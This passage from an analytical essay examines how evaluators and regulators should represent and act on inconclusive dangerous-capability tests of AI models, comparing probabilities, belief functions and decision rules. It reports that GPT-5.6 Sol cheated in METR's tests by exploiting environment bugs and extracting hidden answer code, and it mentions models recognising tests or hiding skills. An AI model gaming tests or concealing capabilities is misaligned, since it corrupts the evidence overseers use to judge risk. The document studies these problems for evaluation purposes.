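The running example assumes that everyone agrees on which attempts failed. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this assumption.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It measures how long human experts take to complete each task in its suite, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

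GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

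| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

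A small version of this problem can make the running example inconclusive in a new way. Suppose the model reached the right result in three of the 40 attempts, but did so by finding the answer in a file the testers had forgotten to remove. Assuming perfect elicitation and a uniform prior over the success rate, the probability of D is 0.12 if those three attempts count as failures, 0.14 if they are discarded, and 0.85 if they count as successes. In METR's case, discarding the attempts made a much larger difference because it left no data for several of the long tasks that provided the most information.

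Part of the disagreement is factual, because a model's cheating leaves open whether it could have completed the task honestly. An evaluator using belief functions can record each of the three attempts as "success or failure" and carry the uncertainty through to the result. An evaluator using probabilities can estimate the chance that each attempt would have been an honest success. Both methods work, but a single probability doesn't show how much of the result comes from that estimate.

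The rest of the disagreement is about what the testers want to measure. A model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some skill at hacking, which could count towards a claim about cyber capability, but not that it can do the research or programming the task was meant to represent. Further testing cannot settle which of these matters. If an evaluator gave the three scoring rules equal weight and averaged the results, D would have a probability of 0.37, which is wrong under all three. Treating the choice of rule as uncommitted mass would also mislead readers, who would take it for missing evidence about the model.

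METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own test had not settled the question, so it relied on background evidence, namely other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but it made the conclusion more dependent on figures from the developer.

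### Room at the top

In May 2026, METR reached the ceiling of its task suite when it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". It added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the model's time horizon exceeds 100 hours. An evaluator who uses probabilities must spread belief over values above 16 hours. If every doubling between 16 and 256 hours is equally probable, the probability of exceeding 100 hours is 0.34. If the range extends to 1,024 hours, the probability is 0.56. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed upper limit.

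A belief function represents this result better, as it did for the saturated cyber test. For example, if the evaluator puts a mass of 0.95 on "16 hours or more" and leaves the rest uncommitted, the claim that the horizon exceeds 100 hours has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A Bayesian can preserve this information by reporting that the result is a lower limit, but loses it by reporting only the probability that the horizon exceeds 100 hours.

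Neither method helps if an evaluator does not know that the test has a ceiling and so records the 16 hours as an exact measurement. Belief in "not above 100 hours" would then be high for no good reason.

Developers are likely to reach such ceilings more often as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff describes AI agents doing better on a long project than a naive reading of their time horizon would suggest. The staff member guesses that time horizons on software tasks like METR's will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubts that colleagues can create tasks long enough to measure them.

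METR published an update in November 2026 under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

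These tasks give testers more room to distinguish strong models, but they are harder to score because people have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, whereas a program can check whether software works. Testers may therefore avoid a ceiling effect but disagree about the scores.

Models can quickly reach the maximum score even on a test designed to stay difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

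If the 12 attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78% with 95% confidence. But success rates alone cannot show how far ahead of GPT-6 Astra it is. AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities.

### A fixed and exact claim

D has an exact threshold of 5%, but many real thresholds use phrases such as "significant uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm. Evaluators can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed such a threshold.

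Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

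Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A few days later, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its autonomy threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, argues that no one can be confident in that decision given METR's findings.

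Some of this dispute may be about facts, since METR's headline estimate includes a newer internal model. But the ambiguity of "dramatic" could produce it alone. Suppose METR's range is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. If "dramatic" means at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, the probability that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is about 0.9. The probability is about 0.5 if it means at least 2 times, and 0.13 if it means at least 2.5 times.

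A reader can't tell from a single probability which meaning of "dramatic" the evaluator chose. A belief function has the same problem unless the evaluator explains that some of the uncommitted mass comes from the wording. More data about Anthropic's progress would narrow the range of 1.3 to 3, but would not determine what "dramatic" means.

Thresholds for biological risk raise the same difficulty. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original its ideas were.

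Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. The blogger agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Without an answer, an evaluator cannot calculate a probability or a belief that the model is above the threshold. The wet-lab trial measured a clearer outcome, whether participants completed the core tasks, but a regulator would still have to decide how large an increase counts as significant.

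#### Claims that change after the test

Even an exact claim can change its meaning over time. In an early cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

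Both results can be correct if the claim is about what the model can do with particular tools. But a release decision usually needs a claim that covers tools people will build while the model is in use. The evaluator must then lower the estimated chance of elicitation to allow for future improvements, which nobody can test yet.

A belief function can at least make the change visible. Suppose the testers put a mass of 0.61 on not D, and the model later completes the task reliably with new tools. If an evaluator puts a mass of 1 on D for the later result and combines the two results without normalising, the mass assigned to conflict is 0.61. A conflict this large suggests a problem but doesn't identify it, since the first set-up may have been poor or the two tests may have addressed different claims. Normalising gives D a belief of 1 and removes the conflict from the result. A Bayesian who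 reports only the final probability also omits the disagreement, although anyone can find it by comparing the dated results.

### Known reliabilities

The running example depends heavily on the 0.7 chance of elicitation, which nobody has measured. The situation is little better in real evaluations. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* states that no principled method exists to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance.

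Both approaches need this number. The uncommitted mass in a belief function at least shows readers that the test was limited, but it doesn't show them that the 0.7 was a guess. Testers have more freedom to make the result look conclusive when they know less about their set-up.

A regulator can work backwards to find how reliable the set-up would have to be. For 40 failures to bring the plausibility of D below 0.2, the chance of elicitation must be at least 0.92. The regulator then only has to judge whether the testers have good evidence for a figure that high.

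#### Recovering a known capability

Testers could measure the chance of elicitation on reference models, as Kaur suggests. One team would prepare some models with the capability and some without it. For safety, the team could use a harmless skill of similar difficulty instead. A second team, which does not know which models have the skill, would test them all with its usual tools, time and effort. Among the models that have the skill, the share in which the second team finds it is an estimate of the chance of elicitation.

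The models without the skill provide a check on false alarms. If the second team reports the skill in some of them, a success in the real evaluation is weaker evidence than it appears.

Using few reference models leaves the plausibility of D uncertain. If the team finds the skill in 14 of 20 capable models, the estimate is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.88. Across that interval, the plausibility of D after the 40 failures falls from 0.60 to 0.23. If the team finds the skill in 140 of 200 models, the plausibility falls only from 0.45 to 0.34 across the corresponding interval.

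These intervals assume that the reference models are independent. Twenty variants of one original model might all respond to the same prompts and tools. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, their effective sample size is about three. Testers would learn more from a few models with different origins than from many variants of one.

The reference models must also resemble the model under evaluation. A skill that developers recently trained into a model may be easier to find than one that emerged from general training, in which case the estimate of 0.7 would be too high. It would also be too high if the reference models were less able to recognise a test than the model under evaluation. A larger sample would only make testers more confident in the wrong figure. Testers could reduce the risk of an overestimate by including models trained to hide a known skill, but these may not hide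 it the way a capable model would on its own.

#### Judgement and past experience

When testers have no reference models, they can ask experts or look at how earlier null results turned out. But experienced evaluators have recently underestimated AI progress, as AISI did with its simulated network. According to thezvi, METR's team also had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since surprises attract more attention than correct predictions.

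Records of earlier tests would be more useful if they covered every null result, not only those later overturned. Testers could retest a random sample of old models with better tools and count how often they find a capability that the first test missed. This would give only a minimum rate of missed capabilities, because the better tools could miss some too.

An outside reader also has to judge how reliable the report is. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's study, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

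A regulator who sees only the published version could further discount evidence that outsiders cannot check, but would have even less basis for choosing the size of that discount than the testers had for the 0.7.

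## Deciding and reporting when the result stays open

A regulator may have to decide on safeguards before anyone resolves the doubts about a test. The choice between a probability and a belief function then matters only if it could change the decision. In the running example, the 40 failures put a mass of 0 on D and 0.61 on not D, and left 0.39 uncommitted. The regulator needs a way to choose an action based on these three numbers.

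### Converting the masses to one probability

One way is to turn the masses into a single probability for D. Analysts have at least three methods:

- Dividing the uncommitted mass in proportion to the committed masses gives D a probability of 0, because D has no mass of its own.
- Dividing it equally gives D a probability of 0.20. This is Smets's pignistic rule, named after *pignus*, the Latin for a bet, according to *An introduction to DSmT* (2009).
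- Normalising the plausibilities, which means dividing Pl(D) by the sum of Pl(D) and Pl(not D), gives 0.39/1.39, or 0.28.

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the proportional method, which treats a lack of support for D as a lack of danger. He compares the ignorance in the formula to a uniform prior of 0.5, but combining the masses with that prior gives 0.28, while his formula gives 0.

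The table compares the methods, using unrounded masses.

| Model | Proportional | Equal | Normalised plausibilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untested | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 40 failures | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| After 40 failures and the knowledge test | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Strong evidence on both sides | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single weak proxy result raises the proportional figure from 0 to 0.22. The other two methods are less sensitive, but they give the untested model and the disputed model the same probability.

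Smets argued that equal division is the only rational conversion. As Denœux (2018) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Smets reasoned that if chance decides which of two belief functions applies, the final probability should be the average of their separate probabilities, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two models a customer receives. One is untested, and testers have proved that the other lacks the capability. Their probabilities of being dangerous are 0.5 and 0, so the customer's model should have a 0.25 probability of being dangerous. The coin toss puts a mass of 0.5 on "not dangerous" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Equal division then gives the required 0.25, but normalising the plausibilities gives 0.33.

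The 40 failures are a different kind of evidence from the coin, which lands the same way whatever the models can do. A dangerous model is more likely to fail every attempt if the set-up is faulty. Normalising the plausibilities accounts for this because it is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with equal priors. It is therefore the better conversion for a test result, provided the evaluator is willing to defend those priors.

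Both methods also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the possibilities. If the evaluator splits D into "High" and "Critical", the uncommitted 0.39 covers three possibilities instead of two. Without any new evidence, the total probability of D then rises from 0.20 to 0.26 under equal division and from 0.28 to 0.44 under normalised plausibilities. Smets's claim of rationality holds only for a fixed list of possibilities, as he specifies in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013). *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls it ironic that the pignistic rule relies on an ad hoc principle that people adopted belief functions to avoid.

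### When the method changes the decision

Suppose that requiring safeguards causes a loss of 1 and prevents all harm from the capability. Releasing the model without them causes no loss if D is false and a loss of L if D is true. A regulator who wants to minimize expected loss should require safeguards if the probability of D is above 1/L.

The regulator can also decide without converting the masses to probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator assigns all uncommitted mass to the worst outcome for the action being considered. For an unguarded release that outcome is D, so the expected loss is 0.39 × L.

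| Method | Weight on D | Cost of unguarded release, L = 3 | Cost of unguarded release, L = 10 | Safeguards are cheaper if L is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.95 | 5.1 |
| Bayes' rule, prior of 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 2.81 | 3.6 |
| Worst case | 0.39 | 1.17 | 3.90 | 2.6 |

At L = 10, both the Bayesian and the user of the worst-case rule choose safeguards. At L = 3, only the user of the worst-case rule does. Someone using the proportional method would never require safeguards after a null result, even if the loss from a mistake could be a million times the cost of the safeguards. The other three methods lead to different decisions only when L is between 2.6 and 5.1.

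The prior makes a much larger difference. Safeguards have the lower expected loss when L is above 1.3 if the prior is 0.9, but only when L is above 24 if the prior is 0.1. Two regulators are therefore more likely to disagree because of their priors than because one uses probabilities and the other uses belief functions.

#### Estimating L

Estimates of L can differ even more. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers a case in which AI enables a further 10 percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza. If a study of attackers' operations also produced significant results, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages.

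If safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevented all of this damage, L would be 120. Safeguards would be cheaper at any probability above 0.8%, so even a regulator with a prior of 0.1 would require them. But GovAI describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain, and the $1 billion is only an illustration. If the damage were a hundred times smaller, L would be 1.2, and a regulator using the worst-case rule would favour release without safeguards.

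#### When more testing is worthwhile

Further testing helps with this decision only if it could change the regulator's choice. For the evaluator who thinks the chance of elicitation is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1, a check that revealed the true figure would change the probability of D from 0.28 to either 0.39 or 0.11.

At L = 3, the regulator requires safeguards if the probability is above 0.33, so the check could change the decision. It would reduce the expected cost by about 0.11, so it is worth up to 11% of the cost of the safeguards. At L = 10, the regulator requires safeguards in both cases, because both probabilities are above 0.10. The check would be worth nothing for this decision, although it might still help with later models.

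### Between the best and the worst case

The worst-case rule can be too strict. An untested model has a plausibility of 1, so the regulator would require safeguards whenever L is above 1, even for a small, old model that nobody considered worth testing. Recording background knowledge about such models as evidence would lower the plausibility. The regulator can also use a less pessimistic rule.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The weight on the worst case is called the pessimism index, α, and the best case gets the remaining 1 − α. For an unguarded release in the running example:

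expected cost = α × 0.39L + (1 − α) × 0

The regulator requires safeguards if α is above 0.85 at L = 3, or above 0.26 at L = 10. Here, setting α to 0.5 gives the same decisions as dividing the uncommitted mass equally, and setting it to 0.72 gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5.

Denœux reports an argument by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz for using the Hurwicz rule when choosing in complete ignorance. They proposed several conditions for a rational choice. For example, the choice should not change when a circumstance is split into two versions with identical results, or when an option is added that the person does not choose. They proved that, under some regularity assumptions, a choice that meets all their conditions depends only on the best and worst result of each action.

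Averaging over all circumstances fails the first of these tests. In Denœux's example, an investor compares stocks by their average payoff across three economic scenarios. Dividing one scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars" changes which stock the investor buys. Equal division of uncommitted mass has the same weakness, which is why splitting D into High and Critical changed D's probability.

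The argument does not determine α. Denœux describes one proposal that interprets α as the decision-maker's subjective probability that the unresolved part will turn out badly. An evaluator who avoided choosing a prior for D would then have to choose something similar at the last step. Another proposal sets α according to how much mass is uncommitted. If α were 0.39 in the running example, safeguards would be the lower-loss choice only when L is above 6.6. Denœux considers this proposal weakly justified. A regulator who uses the Hurwicz rule should therefore choose α before seeing the test results, so that the desired decision cannot influence it.

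### The betting argument for a single probability

The worst-case and Hurwicz rules let a regulator act without giving D a single probability. A well-known argument holds that this is irrational. It has four premises:

1. A person's degree of belief in a claim is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.
2. The person has one such price for every claim and will either buy or sell at it.
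3. The person accepts every bet at a fair price, whatever other bets they have accepted.
4. It is irrational to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Suppose an evaluator uses belief as the price, selling tickets on D for 0 and tickets on not D for 0.61. Someone who buys one of each pays 0.61 and collects 1 whether or not the model has the capability, so the evaluator always loses 0.39. If the evaluator instead buys tickets at prices set by plausibility, it pays 1.39 for a pair that returns only 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Only prices that add up to 1 prevent a Dutch book here, which is the argument for requiring degrees of belief to be probabilities.

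Smets accepted this for decisions but not for beliefs. In his model, people keep their beliefs as masses while they gather and combine evidence, and convert them to probabilities only when they have to act.

#### The right not to bet

A common reply is to reject the second premise. An evaluator can have separate buying and selling prices and refuse to trade at prices in between. For D, the evaluator would buy a ticket for 0 and sell one for 0.39. For not D, the prices would be 0.61 and 1. No combination of bets at these prices guarantees a loss.

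An evaluator who refuses to bet can miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers the evaluator a ticket on D for 0.1 and a ticket on not D for 0.7. The evaluator would refuse each offer on its own, although buying both tickets would guarantee a profit of 0.2. To avoid missing this profit, the evaluator would have to consider the offers together.

A regulator who must decide about a release cannot refuse to bet, because allowing the release and requiring safeguards are both decisions. But this does not make the second premise true, because the regulator only has to choose one action and does not have to buy and sell bets at the same price. The worst-case rule is enough to make that choice.

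#### Ellsberg's choices

The statistician Leonard Savage argued for a single probability from conditions for rational choice rather than from bets. He concluded that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising expected value under one probability distribution. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect the choice between them.

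Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate this principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less probable than red and the second implies that it is more probable, so no single probability for black fits both.

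A belief function can represent this urn with a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "black or yellow". In the worst case, a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on black has no chance. A bet on "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance and a bet on "red or yellow" has a 1/3 chance. Someone who uses the worst-case rule therefore makes the same choices as Ellsberg's participants. The pignistic rule gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so it explains neither preference.

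Ellsberg's experiments show how people choose, not how they ought to, so a follower of Savage can say that the participants made a mistake. But Denœux notes that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule, which supports the participants' choices, from rationality conditions of their own. The two sides therefore disagree about which conditions a rational person must accept.

This can affect how a regulator ranks two models. Suppose extensive testing gives another model a well-supported 0.30 probability of having the capability. The model in the running example looks slightly safer than that with a prior of 0.5, at 0.28, but more dangerous under the worst-case rule, at 0.39. A regulator who makes many similar decisions and knows how earlier ones turned out has good reason to use probabilities, because the average loss depends on how often such models are dangerous. The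 case for a single probability is weaker for a new kind of harm with no such record.

### What developers do in practice

In their public decisions, developers have usually acted because they could not rule out a capability, without calculating expected costs. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections. Anthropic could not rule out the need for them because Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations.

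Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computation and could occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

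That possibility supports acting early, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but may be unable to undo harm from an unguarded release. The calculation with L omits this difference because it treats the choice as final.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Both decisions were precautionary, made without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI also tightened security around GPT-6 Astra while it was still unresolved whether the model had Critical cyber capability.

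In terms of belief functions, the developers acted because D was plausible, although belief in it may have been low. They published no probability or estimate of L, so an outsider cannot tell how plausible D must be before they act.

#### A different approach to the higher threshold

Anthropic uses CB-1 for capabilities involving known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for those involving new ones. Its *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help.

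Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. It used the same chemical and biological protections for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5, again treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities. A developer can treat a model as having a capability without proof that it does. For CB-2, Anthropic instead judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, despite substantial doubt.

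The evidence behind such a judgement can be close to a null result. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion for that model depended mostly on its failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. The model did not provide the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice that the threshold requires. As with the 40 failures, the strength of this evidence depends on how well the participants elicited the model's abilities.

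Anthropic took a third approach to its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report covers much of what the company would have had to explain if the threshold had been crossed, so less depends on the uncertain judgement.

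### What frameworks require when a result is open

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy explicitly required the higher standard of safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic described its decision to apply these safeguards as proactive, but the policy seems to have required them once the company could no longer determine that the model was far enough below the threshold.

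Such a rule must specify, before testing begins, which results count as open. A reply from the company's side in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes a "yellow line", the score beyond which an evaluation can no longer rule out that a model has reached the capability threshold. A model that scores above it may or may not have the capability.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, models had by then entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which they seemed close to thresholds but nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

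Under this standard, the developer has to make up for an open result, for example with evidence about its safeguards. But the standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known weapons, and for new weapons to extend those protections to more uses.

Some thresholds in the current policy apply when a danger is merely plausible. One covers AI systems whose access and ability could plausibly let them carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Another applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. These thresholds are more like tests of plausibility than of belief, although the policy gives no number for "plausible".

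Revising a threshold can also change which results count as open. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover significant help to attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed it to cover only AI that can replace scarce world-leading experts. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening and objects that the model's safety report described it as a clarification. The criticism has some force, because a month later Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have met the old description. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the relevant threat better.

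#### Vague commitments and the law

Other developers' frameworks leave much to the developers' discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

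This vagueness matters because laws refer to the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework states only that the developer "may consider" safeguards after an open result, it would be hard to show that the developer violated it.

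In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as incomplete elicitation, but developers choose its size. A developer could meet this requirement by acting on the plausibility of D, or by lowering the probability at which it applies safeguards.

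### A report format for open results

An evaluator can make an open result easier to act on by listing the claim, the evidence on each side, what remains uncommitted and why, and what would settle the question. The table shows such a report for the running example.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the test's prompts and tools, the model completes the task in at least 5% of attempts. |
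| Evidence for | The model outscored experts on a related knowledge test. Mass on D: 0.3, by judgement. |
| Evidence against | The model failed all 40 attempts. Mass on not D: 0.61. |
| Uncommitted after the failures, and why | 0.30 because the set-up may not elicit the capability, and 0.09 because a capable model could fail every attempt by chance. |
| What would rule D in | Five genuine successes in 40 new attempts. |
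| What would rule D out | 59 failures with a set-up that elicits the capability in at least 95% of capable reference models. |

The last two entries depend on the regulator's standard. Five successes in 40 attempts would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 5%. The 59 failures with better elicitation would lower the plausibility of D to just under 0.10. Agreeing on these entries before the test would also prevent disputes about which result would have changed the decision.

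Keeping the evidence for and against D separate lets readers apply their own prior or combination rule. Testers can use the reasons for the uncommitted mass to decide what to do next. They would improve the set-up to reduce the 0.30 and run more attempts to reduce the 0.09. The report should list disagreements about scoring or the meaning of a threshold under the claim and give a separate result for each interpretation.

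#### PASS, FAIL and NOT ESTIMABLE

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a protocol that uses labels instead of masses. It is designed for systems whose own behaviour determines what data a test collects. If a system never enters a certain state, for example, the test cannot show how it would behave there. The protocol labels each hypothesis about the system separately as PASS, FAIL or NOT ESTIMABLE, and allows no overall verdict.

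Zhu and Chang ran a trial on a simulated system with 24 components, each at three levels of demand. Before scoring each of the 72 combinations, they checked whether the test had collected enough data to support a comparison. In 18 cases it had not, so they reported a refusal to score instead of a success or a failure.

They also tested 20 healthy components and wrongly flagged none. They gave a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate instead of reporting it as zero, using the same formula that gives 7.2% for 40 failures. The bound was below the 20% limit they had set in advance. Their report format pairs each kind of result with a conclusion that readers must not draw from it. Evaluators could likewise state next to the 0.61 that it is not the probability that the model is safe.

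In the running example, the hypothesis might be that the success rate is below 5%. If the testers had agreed to score the test only after measuring the chance of elicitation on reference models, the label would be NOT ESTIMABLE, because nobody has measured the assumed chance of 0.7. This rule would keep a guess from producing a precise result. If they had agreed to accept the 0.7, the label would be FAIL, because the upper bound is 7.2% even with perfect elicitation. FAIL means only that the test did not establish that the capability is absent, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model has the capability.

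The labels also hide differences of degree. Ten failures and 40 failures would receive the same label, although the mass on not D is 0.28 after ten failures and 0.61 after 40. But masses alone do not show whether the test met a standard that the testers had set in advance, so a report could usefully include both the label and the masses.

Zhu and Chang tested the protocol only in a simulator and warn against copying its cutoffs elsewhere. They add that refusals may be concentrated in rarely used parts of a system, which would then go unexamined. For dangerous capabilities, the tasks that are hardest to test safely may most often receive NOT ESTIMABLE. A regulator should therefore decide in advance which safeguards that label requires. If it requires none, a developer could avoid safeguards by running tests too weak to produce a score.
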